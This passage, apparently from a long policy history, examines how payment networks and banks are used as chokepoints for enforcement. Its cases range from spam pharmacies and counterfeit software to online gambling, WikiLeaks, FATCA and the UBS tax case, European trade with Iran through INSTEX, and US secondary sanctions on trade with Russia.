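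The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card for each so that the card's issuer could tell them which bank had requested the payment. To stay within the law, they avoided prescription drugs and any software they didn't already have a licence for. The issuer approved 76 of the payments, and the sellers collected on 56. Only 13 acquiring banks handled the 76 approved payments, and three of those banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them.

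That figure is the share of advertising that depended on the three banks, which may differ from their share of sales. It is also based on the assumption that every site in a programme used the same bank, as nearly all the test purchases suggested. Even so, the contrast with the rest of the business is large. These were the sellers' options in 2011.

| What the seller had to replace | Cost | Delay | Alternatives |
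|---|---|---|---|
| Web domain | Under $1 when bought in bulk | Minutes | About 900 accredited registrars |
| Server | From about $30 a month, with a host that ignored complaints | Almost none | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers |
| Merchant account | Setup fees, and often money left at the old bank | Five days to several weeks | A small group of banks willing to take the risk |

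The team kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but almost all moved to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, and it was also in Azerbaijan.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that direct pressure on the acquiring banks would work fast enough, partly because the sales might be legal where those banks were. They proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain online payments to the banks on the list. Enforcers could then move faster than sellers, since a few test purchases would reveal a seller's new bank within days, while the seller could need weeks to find another.

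### What complaints from brand owners did

Companies whose products the sellers were copying still tried to act against them through the acquiring banks, by way of the card networks. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, announced larger fines, and required banks that took on new high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity capital. Meanwhile, the White House had helped brand owners and payment firms agree on how to handle complaints.

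1. A brand owner buys its own product from a suspect site.
2. It sends the evidence to the card network.
3. The network works out which acquiring bank took the payment and tells the bank to act.
4. The bank deals with the seller, or pays fines that rise with each further violation. In the end it could lose the right to offer merchant accounts at all.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results in *Priceless*. Over two years, they placed 429 successful orders with 40 programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The researchers then looked at what happened to their next order from the same programme.

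| Next order after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Sellers usually lost their bank after a complaint, but they were only slightly more likely to halt completely than sellers that lost an account for another reason. The comparison is rough because brand owners chose whom to complain about, and some sellers may have been refusing the researchers' orders on purpose.

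But changing banks was expensive. Acquiring banks often held back 10% of a risky seller's sales revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller taking $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back and lose it all when the account closed. McCoy and colleagues report that such losses could exceed $1 million.

The software sellers fared worst. From November 2011 one large software company complained about all the affiliate programmes that sold counterfeit software, and complained again whenever one opened a new account. A bank that accepted such a client could expect trouble within weeks, so even banks that specialised in risky business had little reason to take one. OEMPay, one of the programmes, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A week after declaring that the sun was setting on the trade, a member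 of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programmes selling software had closed. Unlike the enforcer in the earlier example of the trader, the software company found each new account quickly and made it hard to move.

The drug sellers had more money and faced less systematic pressure, and most stayed in business. McCoy and colleagues did not measure the sellers' revenue directly, so the evidence of their losses comes mainly from what they told one another. One drug affiliate complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm." Another said that only about a tenth of his orders were going through after his programme began asking new customers for photo ID.

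The programme had introduced the identity checks to catch test buyers, but the checks also drove away real customers. Two software programmes kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could file complaints about that brand. Others misdescribed their business to the banks. In 2010 nearly 90% of the drug payments carried the correct code, but by mid-2012 only about 30% did. The miscoding made it harder for issuing banks to follow the earlier study's proposal and refuse payments by type. Some programmes turned to money transfers, electronic cheques or Bitcoin, but by all accounts these did not save the software sellers.

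Later reports of success come from people close to the original work. Google (2015), which had helped fund the first study, listed the disruption of payments to these drug and software sellers among the achievements of its academic partners. Park's (2016) dissertation, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, which McCoy co-supervised, found that similar pressure limited services that knock websites offline for a fee.

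### The 2006 gambling law

Brand owners acted through agreements with the card networks, but for online gambling Congress had already legislated. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act took effect on 13 October 2006. *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006* (2012), a fact sheet from the advocacy group Stop Predatory Gambling, lists the difficulty of prosecuting offshore operators as one reason for the act. The act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payment for illegal online bets, and it ordered the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for payment firms. The agencies published the rules in the Federal Register as *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008), and firms had to comply from 1 December 2009.

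Only card systems had a code that let banks recognise and block a gambling payment while processing it. For cheques, wires and automated transfers, the rule excused most banks in the chain and relied on the gambling company's bank to check its own customers. That did little about companies that banked abroad. Many banks asked the government for a list of illegal operators to block, like the sanctions lists they already used. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve refused because deciding who belonged on it would have meant interpreting every state's gambling laws, and because operators could change their payment details so easily that the list would soon be out of date.

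Foreign operators responded to the law differently. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company listed in London, stopped taking American bets when the act was signed, although most of its revenue came from the United States. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, both privately owned, stayed. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged their founders, among others, and accused them of disguising players' payments as purchases from invented online shops. The payment rules alone had not kept determined operators out, and it is uncertain how much they reduced American betting overall.

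The law also led banks to block payments for legal bets. The card code shows that a payment is for gambling, but not whether the bet is legal where the customer lives. The act protects a bank that blocks a payment it reasonably believes to be illegal, so the cautious choice is to block all gambling payments. According to American Banker's *U.S. Policymakers Push To Enforce Gambling Ban*, racing organisations warned during the drafting that the rules would stop lawful bets on horses and dogs. When New Jersey opened legal online casinos in 2013, many banks kept declining players' cards, which had the same effect on those players as de-risking.

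### Rules without a court

A published law stopped gamblers' payments, but the rules on counterfeit goods came from private agreements. Bridy (2015) traces the origins of these agreements in *Internet Payment Blockades*. In 2004 Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, sued Visa and Mastercard for serving websites that sold stolen copies. The courts dismissed the case, and brand owners also failed to get a law through Congress. With White House encouragement, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and PayPal then adopted a voluntary procedure in 2011 for cutting off sellers accused of piracy or counterfeiting. Bridy objects that payment firms now judge accusations that would otherwise go before a court, and that the procedure extends American law to foreign websites.

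Few people felt sorry for sellers of fake Viagra, but the objection became much harder to dismiss when payment companies cut off WikiLeaks. In December 2010, days after the site began publishing American diplomatic cables, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its donations, though no court had found it guilty of a crime. PayPal cited a letter from the State Department, according to the Cato Institute, and Bridy reports that congressional staff had pressed Visa and Mastercard directly. Julian Assange, the site's founder, said the cut-off cost it 95% of its revenue, a figure that outsiders could not check. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler argued that this informal route let companies go well beyond what a court would have ordered.

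Courts were slow to intervene. Techdirt's *Iceland Court Orders Visa To Start Processing Wikileaks Payments Again* reported that in July 2012 a court in Reykjavík gave Valitor, the former Visa Iceland, two weeks to resume processing the donations. The court found that Valitor had broken its contract. By then WikiLeaks had gone nineteen months without most card donations and had started accepting Bitcoin. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled against the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, who had pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop serving a website that carried sex advertisements. The Intercept's *Court Ruling Against Chicago Sheriff Proves Thuggish Anti-WikiLeaks Blockade Was Unconstitutional* (2015) argues that the same principle condemns the pressure over WikiLeaks. The ruling limits what officials may do, but it does not stop a payment firm from dropping a lawful customer on its own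 initiative or after public complaints.

That appears to have happened to video games in July 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, urged payment firms to act over sexual games. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, removed some, and a smaller shop, Itch.io, hid or removed others. Much of the material was legal in the United States. Valve said its payment processors had cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, according to PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*. The rule bars illegal transactions and any that Mastercard, in its "sole discretion", thinks may harm its reputation.

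Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. It said that it allowed "all lawful purchases on our network" but required sellers to prevent unlawful ones. Both accounts can be true, because Mastercard deals with banks, and a processor that fears a penalty can demand removals without any order from the network. But Mastercard's rule covers more than unlawful purchases, so its statement does not fully answer the objection. The EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that payment firms are badly suited to deciding which speech may exist online.

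By the end of March 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission had written to Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and Stripe, warning that it might act against firms that denied customers service over their political or religious views. In its letter to Mastercard, the commission also told the company not to tolerate unlawful refusals by the banks on its network, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* Sellers of adult material may benefit, though the letters were not written for them. On 31 March the manga publisher Manga Planet closed its digital platform, citing payment restrictions as one reason.

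## FATCA: making foreign banks report on American clients, 2010 to now

Tax collectors usually want information from banks, whereas enforcers in the earlier cases mostly wanted banks to stop serving someone. The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income, wherever they live. American banks report the interest they pay each customer to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), so the IRS can easily catch someone who leaves that interest off a tax return. Before 2010, it had little chance of catching someone who kept the money abroad, because foreign banks seldom reported to it. Congress tried to change that with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which takes 30% of the income a foreign bank receives from the United States unless the bank reports its American clients. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Congress used the threat of a chokepoint effect to make banks provide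 the information for a panopticon effect.

### Qualified intermediaries and UBS

From 2001, an earlier programme let a foreign bank sign an agreement with the IRS to become a "qualified intermediary". According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008), the bank could then report and withhold US tax for its foreign clients as a group, without naming them. In return, it had to identify its American clients and report on them individually.

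In *Statement of John DiCicco*, DiCicco (2009), then acting head of the Justice Department's tax division, told senators that the duty to report covered only Americans who held US securities. An American with $5 million in a Swiss account could therefore sell his American shares, buy Swiss ones and disappear from the bank's reports. He still owed US tax on the Swiss dividends, but the IRS would learn of them only if he declared them.

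LGT, a bank owned by Liechtenstein's ruling family, used this gap to help James Marsh, a Florida builder. It advised him to sell the US securities in his accounts. It also treated the accounts as foreign-owned because they were in the names of Liechtenstein foundations that LGT had formed for him. By 2007 the foundations held more than $49 million, and LGT had reported none of it.

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, signed its agreement in 2001 and began undermining it almost at once. Its bankers held about 3,800 meetings with clients in the United States in 2004. UBS told the bankers to say at customs that they were travelling for pleasure, and advised them to change hotels often. The bankers helped clients put accounts in the names of offshore companies, and told them to describe money they brought home as loans from the bank. DiCicco said that American clients hid about $20 billion this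 way, and that UBS failed to withhold about $220 million in tax between 2000 and 2007.

Under the agreement, the IRS could not discover this from the bank's reports. American authorities learned much of it from a former UBS banker, Bradley Birkenfeld, who brought them information in 2007. They arrested him in May 2008 for his part in the scheme, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy in June. In July a federal court let the IRS demand the names of all Americans with undeclared Swiss accounts at UBS. On 18 February 2009 UBS settled the criminal case by agreeing to pay $780 million, close its cross-border business with Americans and hand over some clients' records. Because Swiss secrecy law was an obstacle to the handover, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered it under emergency powers. FINMA (2009) said it had acted to protect the bank's creditors and the stability of the Swiss financial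 system.

The next day the US government sued for the rest of the names, alleging that there might be 52,000 undeclared accounts holding about $14.8 billion. The two governments settled that August, and UBS eventually identified about 4,700 clients. The Justice Department made little use of the list, and a 2014 Senate report, reposted by beSpacific, criticized the department for failing to hold the vast majority of those clients to account.

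Many other Americans came forward because they feared being next. In *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2018) used tax records to estimate that enforcement since 2008 had led about 50,000 people to disclose foreign accounts. They later raised this to about 60,000 people with $120 billion, according to niepelt.ch's *U.S. Tax Enforcement and Offshore Accounts*. Most started reporting their accounts without joining an amnesty or admitting wrongdoing. *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same economists, puts the extra revenue at around $1 billion a year.

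The IRS could not count on a whistleblower like Birkenfeld at every bank. The Senate subcommittee proposed that qualified intermediaries report all their American clients, including those who held no US securities, according to WilmerHale's summary at the time, *PSI Report on "Tax Haven" Banks and US Tax Compliance*. Congress adopted that idea in March 2010 and made it hard for foreign banks to refuse.

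### What the act requires

FATCA applies to foreign banks, brokers, investment funds and some insurers. After several delays, their first reports were due by 31 March 2015.

1. It registers with the IRS and receives an identification number, which American payers check before they send it money.
2. It looks for signs that a client is American, such as a US birthplace or address, and asks the client to confirm. If a private foreign company or trust owns the account, the institution has to find any American who owns more than 10% of it.
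3. Each year it reports the name and tax number of every American client, the balance of the account, and the interest, dividends, sale proceeds and other income paid into it. It can leave out individuals with less than $50,000.
4. It withholds 30% of certain payments to institutions that refuse to take part and to clients who refuse to identify themselves.

Under the act, clients who won't provide documents are "recalcitrant". This group can include a French pensioner who has never been to America but ignores her bank's letters. The act as Congress wrote it also required a bank to close an American's account if local law forbade reporting and the client would not waive that protection.

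Americans whose foreign assets exceed a threshold, which starts at $50,000, must also report those assets themselves, on Form 8938, which they attach to their tax return. The penalty for not filing is $10,000, rising to as much as $60,000 if the taxpayer ignores a warning. The IRS can then compare the banks' reports with the taxpayers'. If a bank in Singapore reports a $2 million account that is missing from the owner's return, the IRS can question the owner.

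A bank that refuses to take part loses 30% of its interest, dividends and similar income from American payers, including income it collects for clients with no ties to the United States. The act also covered the proceeds of selling US securities, but the Treasury postponed that part and in 2018 proposed dropping it.

### One bank's four choices

Johannesen and colleagues write that a foreign bank can report its American clients, stop serving them, sell its US investments, or refuse and pay the withholding tax.

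Suppose a bank in Vienna receives $200 million a year in interest on US bonds and keeps $30 million after paying its depositors and other lenders. The 30% withholding applies to the whole $200 million, so refusing to report would cost the bank $60 million a year, twice what it keeps. Reporting on its American clients would cost $2 million a year. If it closed their accounts, it would still spend $1 million a year checking that new clients aren't American. If it sold the bonds, it could earn $20 million a year elsewhere.

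The bank's best choice depends on how much it earns from its American clients. The table uses invented figures to show its yearly profit from the investments and those clients combined.

| Choice | American clients bring in $3 million | American clients bring in $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Report them | $31 million | $28.5 million |
| Close their accounts | $29 million | $29 million |
| Sell the US bonds | $23 million | $20.5 million |
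| Refuse and pay the 30% | a loss of $27 million | a loss of $29.5 million |

A bank reports its American clients if they bring in more than the extra $1 million it costs to report on them. Otherwise, as when it has only a few small American accounts, it closes them. The $60 million penalty rules out refusing to comply, but it doesn't affect the choice between reporting clients and dropping them. Raising the penalty rate to 50% would therefore not stop a bank in Vienna from closing its American accounts.

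The example applies to income that the United States would not otherwise tax, which usually includes interest on bonds held by foreigners. It already taxes dividends paid to foreigners, so withholding would add less to the tax bill of a bank that mainly held shares.

The 30% withholding has no effect on a bank without US investments, so such a bank could keep its American clients hidden, just as UBS and LGT hid clients who had sold their US securities. But under the qualified-intermediary programme, only the client had to give up US investments to stay hidden. Under FATCA, the bank has to give them up for all its clients, which would be very expensive for any sizeable bank that only wanted to keep a few tax evaders.

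Some institutions refused, or failed to prove that they had complied. American payers withheld more than $4 billion from non-participating institutions for the tax years 2014 to 2022, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Most institutions took part, and ITEP's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)*, a defence of the act by an American tax policy institute, attributes this to the strength of the penalty.

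### Agreements between governments

Banks that wanted to avoid the penalty could still be barred by law from reporting their clients. A Swiss banker who passed a client's name to a foreign tax agency could go to prison, and banks in other countries faced their own secrecy or privacy laws. A bank that obeyed those laws instead of reporting might lose 30% of its American income.

The Treasury resolved the conflict between FATCA and local law by making agreements with foreign governments instead of banks. By 2023 it had agreements with 114 countries, 100 of which used Model 1. Under Model 1, the foreign government passes a law requiring its banks to report American accounts to the country's tax authority, which sends the reports to the IRS. Because local law now requires these reports, a client can no longer complain that the bank broke the law by reporting. Under Model 2, the foreign government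 directs its banks to report straight to the IRS. Switzerland, Hong Kong and Bermuda chose Model 2, although Switzerland signed an agreement in 2024 to move to Model 1.

The agreements also eased the rules on account holders who wouldn't identify themselves. A bank that reports their accounts in the agreed way does not normally have to withhold tax or close the accounts.

The intergovernmental agreements also extended FATCA's reach, because a national law can bind a bank with no US investments, subject to exemptions for some small local institutions. Such a bank may ignore the IRS, but it cannot easily ignore its own tax authority. Johannesen and colleagues counted 27 tax havens, of which 22 had signed agreements. The exceptions were Aruba, Belize, the Cook Islands, Monaco and Sint Maarten.

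In exchange, the United States had to rely on other governments to check the reports. In 2018, 37% of reported accounts lacked an American tax number, and almost all of these came from Model 1 countries. The IRS had promised not to penalise banks there for missing numbers until tax year 2020. Without a number, the IRS often cannot tell which taxpayer owns the account.

### The Common Reporting Standard

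Once governments had made their banks report to the United States, they could also ask them to report accounts held by residents of other countries. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard, and countries first exchanged data under it in 2017. More than 100 countries have adopted it. A bank in Jersey now reports a German resident's account to Jersey's tax authority, which passes the report to Germany.

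The Common Reporting Standard identifies clients by tax residence, while FATCA also covers American citizens who live abroad. No withholding tax enforces the standard. Each government enforces it through national law, under pressure from other members and the threat of blacklisting. Because every participating country collects reports on the others' residents, a bank cannot avoid the standard by selling one country's securities.

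*When Bankers Become Informants* (2025), a study published by the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, reports that the standard covered $12.6 trillion in assets in 2022. The researchers could also examine the records of one bank. In 2018, residents of participating countries held wealth there, and about 81% of it had to be reported by other firms rather than the bank, such as investment advisers, trust managers and companies that set up offshore structures for clients. These firms may depend on a handful of rich families and have little else to lose, which makes them much weaker points of control than a large bank. The share at other banks could be quite different.

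The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard. It receives reports on Americans from around the world and sends much less back. Under the reciprocal Model 1 agreements, it provides some information on the income of foreigners with American accounts, but not their balances, and it does not look for the people behind companies that hold accounts. A Brazilian who wants to hide money from Brazil can therefore open an account in Miami in a company's name. No other government can punish American banks the way FATCA punishes foreign ones, because none controls investments that American banks need as much.

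Tax Justice Network (2017), which campaigns against tax havens, summarised a study that linked this refusal to an unusually large inflow of foreign capital into the United States after 2010. The study compared portfolio investment in havens and elsewhere before and after FATCA. Investors had other reasons to choose the United States in those years, including rising share prices, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the money came for secrecy. American secrecy has since grown in one respect. *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in August that the Treasury had stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to the government. Foreign companies registered in the country still have to report their non-American owners.

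### Assets reported and tax collected

The best evidence on what FATCA uncovered comes from the bank reports for 2015 to 2018, which Johannesen and colleagues, working with IRS staff, cleaned and matched to American tax returns. For 2018 they found about $4 trillion in 4.6 million accounts, compared with some $80 trillion in financial assets held by American households. Almost half of the money, $1.9 trillion, was in tax havens, which held only 14% of the accounts.

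The researchers could trace some of the money to its owners. More than 60% of taxpayers in the top 0.01% by income had a foreign account, most of them in tax havens. Partnerships, which many investment funds use, held only 1.4% of the accounts but 32% of the money. Much of this is probably lawful, since hedge funds often register in places like the Cayman Islands to avoid regulation and reduce their managers' taxes. The researchers could not match the owners of nearly 40% of the money to a tax return.

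The $4 trillion is a total of reported balances. It includes the accounts of people who had always paid their tax. To turn it into revenue, one has to estimate how much income the money earns, what tax applies to that income, and how much more of it people declare because of FATCA. The extra tax is these things multiplied together:

haven wealth × yearly return × tax rate × rise in the share of income declared.

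Johannesen and colleagues applied a return of 5 to 7% to the $1.9 trillion in havens, which gives $95 billion to $133 billion of income a year. They then tried several values for the rest.

| Tax rate | Rise in share of income declared | Extra tax a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 percentage points | $0.7 billion to $1 billion |
| 25% | 35 percentage points | $8 billion to $12 billion |
| 25% | 90 percentage points | $21 billion to $30 billion |

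They did not choose between these figures. The range is so wide because nobody has measured the last factor. If most of these people were already honest, FATCA changed little for them, however much money it revealed. When Congress passed the act, its tax staff predicted it would raise about $8.7 billion over the first ten years, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS's FATCA enforcement fell short, TIGTA says* (2022). The estimate in the middle row is about that much every year.

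Those calculations leave out people who moved their money. De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, tried to detect them. Hidden money cannot be observed directly, so they looked for "round-tripping", in which an American secretly moves money to a haven and invests it back in American shares from there. They compared investment in American shares from havens and from other countries, before and after FATCA. Investment from havens fell by an average of $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion relative to investment from other countries. Total investment from haven accounts into all countries fell by $56.6 billion to $78 billion.

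The method assumes that evaders favour American shares, that they keep their accounts mainly in havens, and that foreign investors did not react to FATCA. The last is the most doubtful, because a haven bank could have sold its American shares to escape the 30% withholding tax, and that would look the same in the data. Even if evaders caused the whole fall, it equalled less than 1% of the $1.9 trillion that Americans still held in havens in 2018.

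Some of the money may have gone into housing and art, which FATCA does not cover when people own them directly. De Simone and colleagues also found more investment in both. Johannesen and colleagues report that tax revenue could rise by another $1.6 billion to $3.3 billion a year if evaders did bring money home and start paying tax on the income.

### What the IRS did with the reports

TIGTA found in April 2026 that the IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA and still did not track how much tax it brought in or whether compliance had changed. IRS officials said that auditors and criminal investigators across the agency used FATCA data, but could not provide figures to support this.

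TIGTA reviewed an IRS campaign against the largest accounts, covering tax years 2019 to 2021. The campaign's filters found 1,609 taxpayers who seemed to have large foreign balances and no Form 8938. After removing bad records and people who had reported the account on another form, staff had 405 left. They referred 164 of these for possible examination, and the IRS examined 12. Five of the 12 had to pay $39.7 million in additional tax and $80,000 in penalties. The 241 people not referred received letters, only 16 of which required an answer. Thirty-four recipients corrected their returns and reported nearly $1.4 million more in tax. The IRS did not penalize any of the 393 people left unexamined for failing to file the form.

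TIGTA thinks the IRS should have fined all of them at least $10,000, which would have raised nearly $4 million. The IRS refused, saying it needed to look at the facts of each case first. There was some reason for caution, because many of the reported balances are implausible. The 405 supposedly held nearly $6.2 trillion, more than Johannesen and colleagues counted for all Americans combined in 2018. Three of them accounted for nearly $6 trillion, far more than any three people own. The auditors dropped those three from their averages, but the 164 people referred for examination still averaged $1.3 billion each, which is also hard to believe in a country with roughly a thousand billionaires. Errors such as a balance in yen entered as dollars could explain many of these cases, and most of the 12 examinations ended without any change.

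But the IRS could have found the errors by sending each person a letter demanding an explanation. It had legal authority to do this, and the 12 examinations brought in an average of $3.3 million each. The IRS probably chose to do so little because it was short of staff, which officials gave as a reason. The division that runs FATCA lost 742 revenue agents in the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress has cut the extra money it gave the IRS in 2022 from $79.4 billion to $37.6 billion.

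The agency's remaining defence is deterrence. A taxpayer who knows that her bank has reported her doesn't know that the IRS may never read the report. In the UBS case, tens of thousands of people disclosed accounts even though the government prosecuted few of the clients it had identified, which suggests that deterrence can work. Its effect may weaken as evaders and their advisers learn how rarely the IRS follows up.

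### The cost to everyone else

Most of the work falls on people and firms that have never evaded American tax. The evidence on how much banks spend is poor. Johannesen and colleagues call the costs "allegedly high" but do not estimate them. About 120,000 institutions sent reports for 2023. If they spent an average of $20,000 each per year, a figure assumed here for scale, the total would be $2.4 billion. That is more than the lowest estimate of the extra tax and well below the middle one. Foreign banks and their customers would bear the cost, while the US Treasury would receive the revenue.

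Defenders reply that FATCA added to work banks already did, since money-laundering rules in almost every country require them to know who their clients are. This is fair for large banks, but knowing who a client is does not give a bank the client's American tax number, and many banks struggled to obtain those numbers. Defenders also say that banks can avoid the penalty by giving up American investments, but the agreements between governments bind banks whether or not they invest in the United States.

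Americans abroad have the strongest complaint about FATCA. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2019 that some foreign banks had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones. Some of those affected had left the United States as infants and learned that they were American when a bank asked where they were born. De Simone and colleagues found that more Americans gave up their citizenship after FATCA, although the act may not have been the only reason.

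These people are seldom the ones Congress had in mind. According to Johannesen and colleagues, the typical reported account is fairly small and belongs directly to an individual outside the tax havens. The 3% of owners with incomes in the top 0.1% hold 46% of the money. The $50,000 threshold was meant to spare small savers, but many banks report every American account because it is simpler. A bank that refuses Americans has no reason to check how much they own.

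Opponents have tried several times to repeal FATCA. Senator Rand Paul introduced repeal bills from 2013 onwards, but none became law. A newer bill from Representative Darin LaHood, described in Money Talks News' *A Relief for Americans Abroad*, would instead change who owes the tax. Americans living abroad could choose to be taxed much like foreigners, filing a US return only for income from the United States. They would first have to show that they had paid their past taxes, and some wealthy people would owe a departure tax. The bill would leave FATCA in place, but fewer Americans abroad would owe the tax it helps collect.

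Meanwhile, the IRS has become stricter with people who report late. A separate 1970 law also requires Americans to report foreign accounts worth more than $10,000 in total to the Treasury. The IRS used to let people who had paid all their tax file these reports late without a penalty. According to Mondaq's *IRS Quietly Terminates Long-Standing Offshore Compliance Program*, it ended that arrangement on 1 July 2026 without a public announcement, and late filers now have to show a good reason or risk a fine, even if they owe no tax.

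## Secondary sanctions and the search for other routes, 2018 to 2026

Foreign governments had changed their own laws so that their banks could comply with FATCA. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union instead made it illegal for European firms to comply with them. Most large European firms left Iran anyway.

### Europe's attempt to keep trading with Iran

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had limited its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The United States restored its sanctions in two stages, in August and November. Many were secondary sanctions, which threatened European firms that dealt with Iran's oil industry or banks.

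In 2017 the French oil company Total signed a contract to develop part of South Pars, an enormous gas field in the Persian Gulf. In May 2018 it said it would leave the project unless Washington gave it a waiver. It explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, American investors held more than 30% of its shares, and it had over $10 billion of capital in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Washington did not grant the waiver, and Total left.

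The European Union tried to keep its firms from withdrawing from Iran by using its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation written against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. In August 2018 it extended the statute to cover the restored Iran sanctions. The statute forbids European firms to comply with the listed American laws and lets them sue for any losses those laws cause. A firm can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if defying those laws would seriously harm it.

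The statute does not oblige anyone to do business in Iran, so a firm can still leave for commercial reasons, and it is hard to prove that its real reason was American pressure. The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem after a German telecom company cancelled the contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, in 2018. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), the court ruled that a firm does not generally have to explain why it ended a contract, but in a lawsuit under the statute it has to prove that it had some reason other than American sanctions. Gerard Hogan, who advised the judges as advocate general, suggested that a consistent ethical policy of refusing customers with links to the Iranian regime might be enough.

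Even a firm that lost such a case risked little. The maximum fine in Germany for breaking the statute was €500,000, while the telecom company's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

The European Union's trade in goods with Iran fell from about €18 billion in 2018 to about €5 billion in 2019, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Imports, mostly oil, fell by more than 90%, and exports by about half.

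### INSTEX

Britain, France and Germany also tried to build a way to pay for trade with Iran without going through the banks. In January 2019 they set up a company in Paris called INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, and Iran created a partner company in Tehran. Suppose a German firm buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian grower, while an Iranian hospital buys €1 million of equipment from a French manufacturer. Under the scheme, the German firm would pay the French manufacturer and the hospital would pay the grower, so no money would have to move between Europe and Iran.

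1. The German importer pays its €1 million to the French manufacturer, through INSTEX.
2. The Iranian hospital pays the same value in rials to the pistachio grower, through the company in Tehran.
3. The two companies check that their ledgers match. Everyone has the right money, and none of it has crossed the Iranian border.

This is the same netting that makes CHIPS cheap, and it too requires payments in each direction to be about equal. In 2019 Europe sold Iran about six times as much as it bought, so netting could have covered at most about a sixth of European exports, even if every trader had used it. Oil sales would have closed the gap, but the three governments limited INSTEX to food, medicine and medical devices, which American sanctions already largely exempted.

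INSTEX also protected banks but not exporters. It kept banks out of the cross-border payment, but the French manufacturer still had American customers, lenders and shareholders. The US Treasury had also warned INSTEX's management that INSTEX itself could face sanctions. INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods in March 2020. Its owners closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it.

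### Executive Order 14114 and trade with Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off most of the largest Russian banks and banned exports of electronics and machinery that Russia could use in weapons. Sellers in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) replaced part of this trade, and many avoided the dollar. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and colleagues found in *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (2023), a study of Russian customs records, that the share of Russia's imports priced in yuan rose from about 3% before the war to about 20% by the end of 2022. Payments in yuan did not clear in New York, so American officials had little control over them.

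On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which closed this gap with the threat Congress had used in 2010 against foreign banks that served Iran. The Treasury could now bar or restrict a foreign bank's American accounts, or freeze its property, for handling a significant transaction, in any currency, that involved Russia's military-industrial base. Earlier secondary sanctions had usually applied only to banks that acted knowingly, but the new order dropped that condition. A bank in Istanbul could lose its New York account over a payment for ball bearings that it believed were going to a tractor factory.

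At first the order mainly covered dealings with Russian firms in a few sectors, such as defence and technology, and payments for listed sensitive goods. On 12 June 2024 the Treasury redefined the military-industrial base to include everyone it had blacklisted under its main Russia sanctions. By press counts, this raised the number of risky counterparties from a little over 1,000 to about 4,500. They now included Russia's two largest banks, Sberbank and VTB, so a foreign bank could face sanctions for handling a payment for shoes if the money came from a Sberbank account.

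Banks reacted to the first order within weeks. Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Russian importers used to pay Chinese suppliers, stopped its Russian business in February 2024. Larger Chinese banks refused payments from blacklisted Russian banks or asked for more documents. Turkish banks closed some Russian companies' accounts, and banks in the UAE delayed payments for Russian oil, sometimes for weeks.

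The effect on trade was clear but limited. China's exports to Russia had grown by 47% in 2023. In March 2024 they were about 16% lower than a year earlier, but over the whole of 2024 they rose by about 4%, to roughly $115 billion. Turkey's exports to Russia fell from about $11 billion in 2023 to about $8.6 billion in 2024. The Treasury was most concerned with a short list of electronics and machine parts found in Russian weapons. Nathaniel Sher, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, found from Chinese customs records that exports of these goods to Russia roughly halved between December 2023 and the following spring.

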